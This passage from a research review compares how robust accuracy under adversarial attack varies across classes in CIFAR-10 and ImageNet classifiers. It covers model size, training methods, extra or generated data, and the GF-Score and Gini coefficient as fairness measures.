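Four papers give results for both a small and a large CIFAR-10 network trained with the same method. Three appeared in the earlier comparison of PGD training and TRADES, and the fourth is *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024). The small network is a ResNet-18 or PreAct ResNet-18 in all four papers. The large one is a WideResNet-28 in Xu and colleagues' paper and a WideResNet-34-10 in the others. The table shows the difference in robust accuracy between the small and large networks under PGD at 8/255, in percentage points.

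| Source | Training | Change in average | Change in worst class | Average minus worst class, small → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | PGD | +4.2 | +3.9 | 26.3 → 26.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | TRADES | +2.0 | +5.8 | 28.3 → 24.5 |
| Li and Liu | TRADES | +2.0 | −1.9 | 26.5 → 30.4 |
| *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* | PGD | −0.8 | +1.3 | 27.6 → 25.5 |
| *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* | TRADES | +2.0 | +3.0 | 24.1 → 23.1 |
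| *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* | PGD | +5.0 | +13.1 | 34.1 → 26.0 |
| *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* | TRADES | +3.0 | +2.5 | 27.7 → 28.2 |

The worst class was more robust in the larger network in six of the seven pairs. Its distance from the average shrank in four pairs and grew in three.

Part of the unusually large 13.1-point gain is probably luck. The small network in that pair scored only 16.8% on its worst class, about 1.6 standard deviations below the mean of three similar PGD runs by Pethick and colleagues. Without this pair, the average gain was 2.4 points for the worst class and 2.1 points for all classes together.

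The last pair is not a controlled comparison either. Its large network is almost certainly the TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues published, because the two have exactly the same clean accuracy, both on average and on the worst class. Its training settings may therefore differ from those of the small network.

The gap between the best and worst classes is available for only two pairs of smaller and larger networks, all trained with PGD. Xu and colleagues measured a gap of 48.4 points in their small network and 47.9 in their large one. Tian and colleagues measured 52.8 points for a ResNet-18 and 46.3 for a WideResNet-32-10. Each network was trained only once, so neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

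### Larger published models

Pethick and colleagues also compared their own ResNet-18 with two larger published networks: a PGD-trained network from Engstrom and colleagues (2019) and Zhang and colleagues' TRADES network. The accuracy of the second-worst class below is calculated from the published averages of the worst two.

| Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD | ResNet-18, PGD training | Larger network, PGD training | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES |
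|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 51.4% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Second-worst class | 24.5% | 35.4% | 40.8% |
| Worst class | 23.5% | 25.9% | 28.1% |
| Average minus worst class | 27.9 points | 29.0 points | 28.8 points |

The worst class improved about as much as the average, so the gap between them stayed at 28 to 29 points. The second-worst class improved far more. Larger networks may narrow the gap for some hard classes but not for the hardest one. However, the ResNet-18's second-worst class may have scored unusually low by chance, since the average of its two worst classes varied by several points between training runs.

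These networks differ in more than size. Three research groups produced them using two training methods, and the groups that published the larger models selected them using the test set.

The training method can matter more than model size for robust accuracy on the worst class. When Pethick and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with their method, which samples weak classes more often, its worst-class accuracy was 32.0%, higher than in either larger network. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* reports a similar result under AutoAttack. Two extra epochs of training with more weight on weak classes raised the worst-class accuracy of a PGD-trained PreAct ResNet-18 from 12.9% to 31.1%, compared with 24.4% for an ordinary PGD-trained WideResNet-34-10. The extra training also lowered the smaller network's average accuracy from 47.4% to 45.5%.

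### Variance at three network sizes

In the experiment with different training radii, Ma and colleagues used three architectures. These are the variances between classes under FGSM at 16/255, in squared percentage points:

| Training radius | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-32-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 190 | 124 | 230 |
| 8/255 | 234 | 236 | 246 |
| 12/255 | 312 | 315 | 258 |
| 16/255 | 352 | 389 | 273 |

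The variance does not rise or fall steadily with model size. At the usual training radius of 8/255, the three models have almost equal variances. The WideResNet had the largest variance of the three at the two smaller radii and the smallest at the two larger ones.

Differences in average accuracy do not explain the WideResNet's low variance at 16/255, because all three networks averaged between 41% and 43% in that test. They do matter under PGD, where the WideResNet trained at 16/255 again had the lowest variance but averaged only 17.1%, compared with 22.5% and 23.9% for the other two. Its standard deviation was 0.60 times its average, the highest ratio of the three.

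### GF-Score

Shah and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by asking whether models with higher overall robustness are more or less equal. Their GF-Score, which needs no attack, starts from how confidently a network classifies an image *x* of class *y*:

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x),\;0\Big\}$$

Here *p_c*(*x*) is the network's confidence in class *c*, between 0 and 1. If the network gives a cat image a confidence of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", the margin is 0.4 and the score is about 0.50. A misclassified image scores 0, and the highest possible score is about 1.25. A class's score is the average of *g*(*x*) over images of that class from a generative model.

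Shah and colleagues describe *g*(*x*) as a certified lower bound on the l2 change needed to alter the network's answer. That cannot be true for every image and network. The confidences depend on a temperature like the one in Temperature-PGD. Changing the temperature alters the score but not the predictions, so the distance to the nearest adversarial example stays the same. With softmax, a very low temperature would give almost every correctly classified image a score near 1.25. Yet even good models misclassify many such images under attack at a radius of 0.5. The best l2 model in Croce and colleagues' analysis classified 95.7% of unmodified images correctly, but only 82.3% under attack at that radius.

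The GF-Score is better read as a measure of confidence than as robust accuracy. Models with similar robust accuracy can have very different scores. Two CIFAR-10 models, listed as Wu2020 and Augustin2020, have robust accuracies of 73.7% and 72.9% on RobustBench, but average scores of 0.105 and 0.488.

Shah and colleagues scored 17 CIFAR-10 models trained for l2 robustness. Cats were the weakest class in 13 models and dogs in the other four. The average score in those four was below 0.13, and the scores for cats and dogs differed by at most 0.016.

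### Why the range and the Gini coefficient disagree

Shah and colleagues found that models with higher average scores had larger gaps between their best and worst classes, and concluded that robustness and fairness are in tension. But their Gini coefficients, which measure inequality relative to the average, tend to be lower for models with higher average scores. This conflict is clearest in their five ImageNet models. The average difference between classes in this table is twice the product of the average score and the Gini coefficient.

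| ImageNet model | Robust accuracy | Average score | Range | Average difference between classes | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman, ResNet-18 | 25.3% | 0.280 | 1.126 | 0.25 | 0.454 |
| Wong2020 | 26.2% | 0.360 | 1.148 | 0.28 | 0.388 |
| Engstrom2019 | 29.2% | 0.446 | 1.196 | 0.32 | 0.361 |
| Salman, ResNet-50 | 35.0% | 0.444 | 1.198 | 0.31 | 0.350 |
| Salman, WideResNet-50-2 | 38.1% | 0.545 | 1.231 | 0.33 | 0.299 |

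The average difference between classes was 28% larger in the most robust model than in the least robust one, but the average score was almost twice as high, so the difference shrank relative to the score.

The range adds little information on ImageNet because the worst class scored between 0 and 0.009 in all five models, so the range is almost the same as the best class's score. The best class scored between 90% and 99% of the maximum.

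The range and the Gini coefficient also give conflicting results for the 17 CIFAR-10 models. Their rank correlations with RobustBench accuracy are 0.60 and −0.67, respectively. The worst class's score also rises with accuracy (rank correlation 0.74), so more robust models have wider ranges because their best classes gain more than their worst.

The range between classes can also be narrow because every class scores low, which is a floor effect. Every class scores higher in Augustin2020 than in Wu2020. Cats, the worst class in Augustin2020, score 0.218, while no class in Wu2020 scores above 0.158. Shah and colleagues nevertheless call Wu2020 the fairest model because its range is only 0.11, compared with 0.43 for Augustin2020, supposedly the least fair.

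Comparing models from one research group gives a cleaner view of size. Three of the CIFAR-10 models come from Rebuffi and colleagues:

| Network | Robust accuracy | Average score | Cat score | Range | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.9% | 0.302 | 0.121 | 0.326 | 0.193 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 78.8% | 0.352 | 0.144 | 0.359 | 0.191 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 80.4% | 0.381 | 0.166 | 0.360 | 0.178 |

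From the smallest network to the largest, the cat score rose by 37%, the average by 26% and the range by 10%. The three Salman models on ImageNet follow the same pattern, with a wider range and a lower Gini coefficient at each larger size.

### More robust models under a real attack

Croce and colleagues tested the RobustBench models on each class using a version of PGD that targets three wrong classes in turn, with 20 steps for each. Average accuracy under this attack was within about 0.5 points of the full AutoAttack result.

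For both l-infinity and l2 models on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes, divided by the average, fell as average robust accuracy rose. For the l-infinity models, Croce and colleagues describe the trend as strong and linear, and conclude that improving robustness reduces the disparity between classes. This contradicts the conclusion of Shah and colleagues but agrees with their Gini coefficients.

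However, if the standard deviation stayed at 16 points, its ratio to the average would still fall from 0.32 to 0.24 as the average rose from 50% to 66%. Croce and colleagues plotted the class accuracies but did not tabulate them, so it is unclear from their results whether the gap in percentage points narrowed.

Four WideResNet-34-10 networks in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* suggest that it may not. TRADES-AWP is a variant that also perturbs the network's weights during training. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

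| Training | Average | Worst class | Average minus worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 51.0% | 22.0% | 29.0 points |
| PGD | 52.5% | 24.4% | 28.1 points |
| TRADES | 52.5% | 23.2% | 29.3 points |
| TRADES-AWP | 56.2% | 25.8% | 30.4 points |

TRADES-AWP was the most robust on average and on the worst class, but it also had the largest gap between the two. The models' averages span only about 5 points, so they provide little evidence about much more robust models.

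Croce and colleagues note that MART is an exception to their trend, because its ratio is noticeably higher than those of other models with similar robustness. The MART network in the table looked much better under ordinary 20-step PGD, where its worst class scored 32.5%, the highest of the four.

They also found that accuracy on deer fell unusually far under l-infinity attacks but not under l2 attacks. Deer scored higher than cats in all 17 of Shah and colleagues' l2 models, which is consistent with this result. The weakest class may therefore depend on the type of perturbation as well as the model.

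### Extra and generated training data

The largest gains in average robustness have come with more training images. In a leaderboard table from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), a WideResNet-70-16 has a robust accuracy of 57.1% without external data and 65.9% with it. Generated images can also make up for a smaller network. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with them was more robust than a WideResNet-34-20 that had 16 times as many parameters but was trained without them.

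Those papers' figures are averages, but the GF-Scores give some indication of how extra data affects the weak classes. Three of the 17 CIFAR-10 models used extra real images and have a counterpart from the same research group. The counterpart from Rebuffi and colleagues used generated images instead.

| Group | Robust accuracy | Worst-class score | Range | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
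| Rebuffi | 80.4% → 82.3% | 0.166 → 0.283 | 0.360 → 0.333 | 0.178 → 0.135 |
| Augustin | 76.3% → 78.8% | 0.242 → 0.335 | 0.385 → 0.319 | 0.135 → 0.105 |
| Gowal | 74.5% → 80.5% | 0.046 → 0.288 | 0.121 → 0.348 | 0.192 → 0.138 |

In all three pairs, the model trained with extra real images had a higher score for its worst class and a lower Gini coefficient. The range widened only in the Gowal pair, where the scores without extra images were too low to allow a wide range. This is the most consistent evidence that a network can be made more equal across classes without a method designed for weak classes. But extra data may also make a network more confident, which would raise the scores without a matching gain in robust accuracy.

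There is less evidence on accuracy under attack, and it is less encouraging. Jin and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, trained with 50 million generated images, still had a class with 0% robust accuracy.

Better generated images could help weak classes indirectly. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that images from a newer generator eliminated the usual loss of robust accuracy late in training. In ordinary PGD training, that loss is often larger for the worst class than on average. Testing this would require per-class results for the same network trained with and without the new images.

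### The most robust current models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench's l-infinity leaderboard, with an average robust accuracy of 53.4%. The best, a WideResNet-94-16, is 75.28% accurate under AutoAttack and 93.6% accurate on unmodified images. It uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) that modifies a network after adversarial training. The technique replaces internal values that are close to their training-set average with that average, so small perturbations have less effect. This raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28%. With the same technique, robust accuracy reached 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet.

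Bunzel and Amini and colleagues report averages over all classes, and no class breakdown of these record models appears to have been published. The average alone is a poor guide to the worst class. The PGD-trained WideResNet-34-10 in the AutoAttack table above averaged 52.5%, with 24.4% on its worst class. There are at least three ways to extrapolate from it to a model that averages 75.28%:

- If the worst class keeps the same ratio to the average, it would reach about 35%.
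- If it stays the same number of points below the average, it would reach about 47%.
- If its error rate keeps the same ratio to the average error rate, it would reach about 61%.

A RobustBench evaluation already classifies every CIFAR-10 test image, so running the existing attack and counting the correct answers by class would show how robust accuracy differs between classes.

Class-wise results are also scarce for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and use attention to relate them. Amini and colleagues applied their technique to both convolutional and attention-based networks, but nearly all class-wise measurements come from ResNets and WideResNets. Benz and colleagues found similar class profiles in five robust ImageNet architectures. This makes a completely different ranking of classes unlikely in transformers, but gives little indication of how large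 the gap between classes would be.

Recent results suggest that the same classes are still difficult for other models. *Generalist++* (2025) compares several adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, all of which were noticeably less accurate on birds, cats, deer and dogs. Its own method helped these four classes most. In *Fairness is essential for robustness*, Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025) improved the worst class by 4.50% and the average by 2.13% in a WideResNet-28-10. Their method adds more varied versions of the training images that are hardest for the network.
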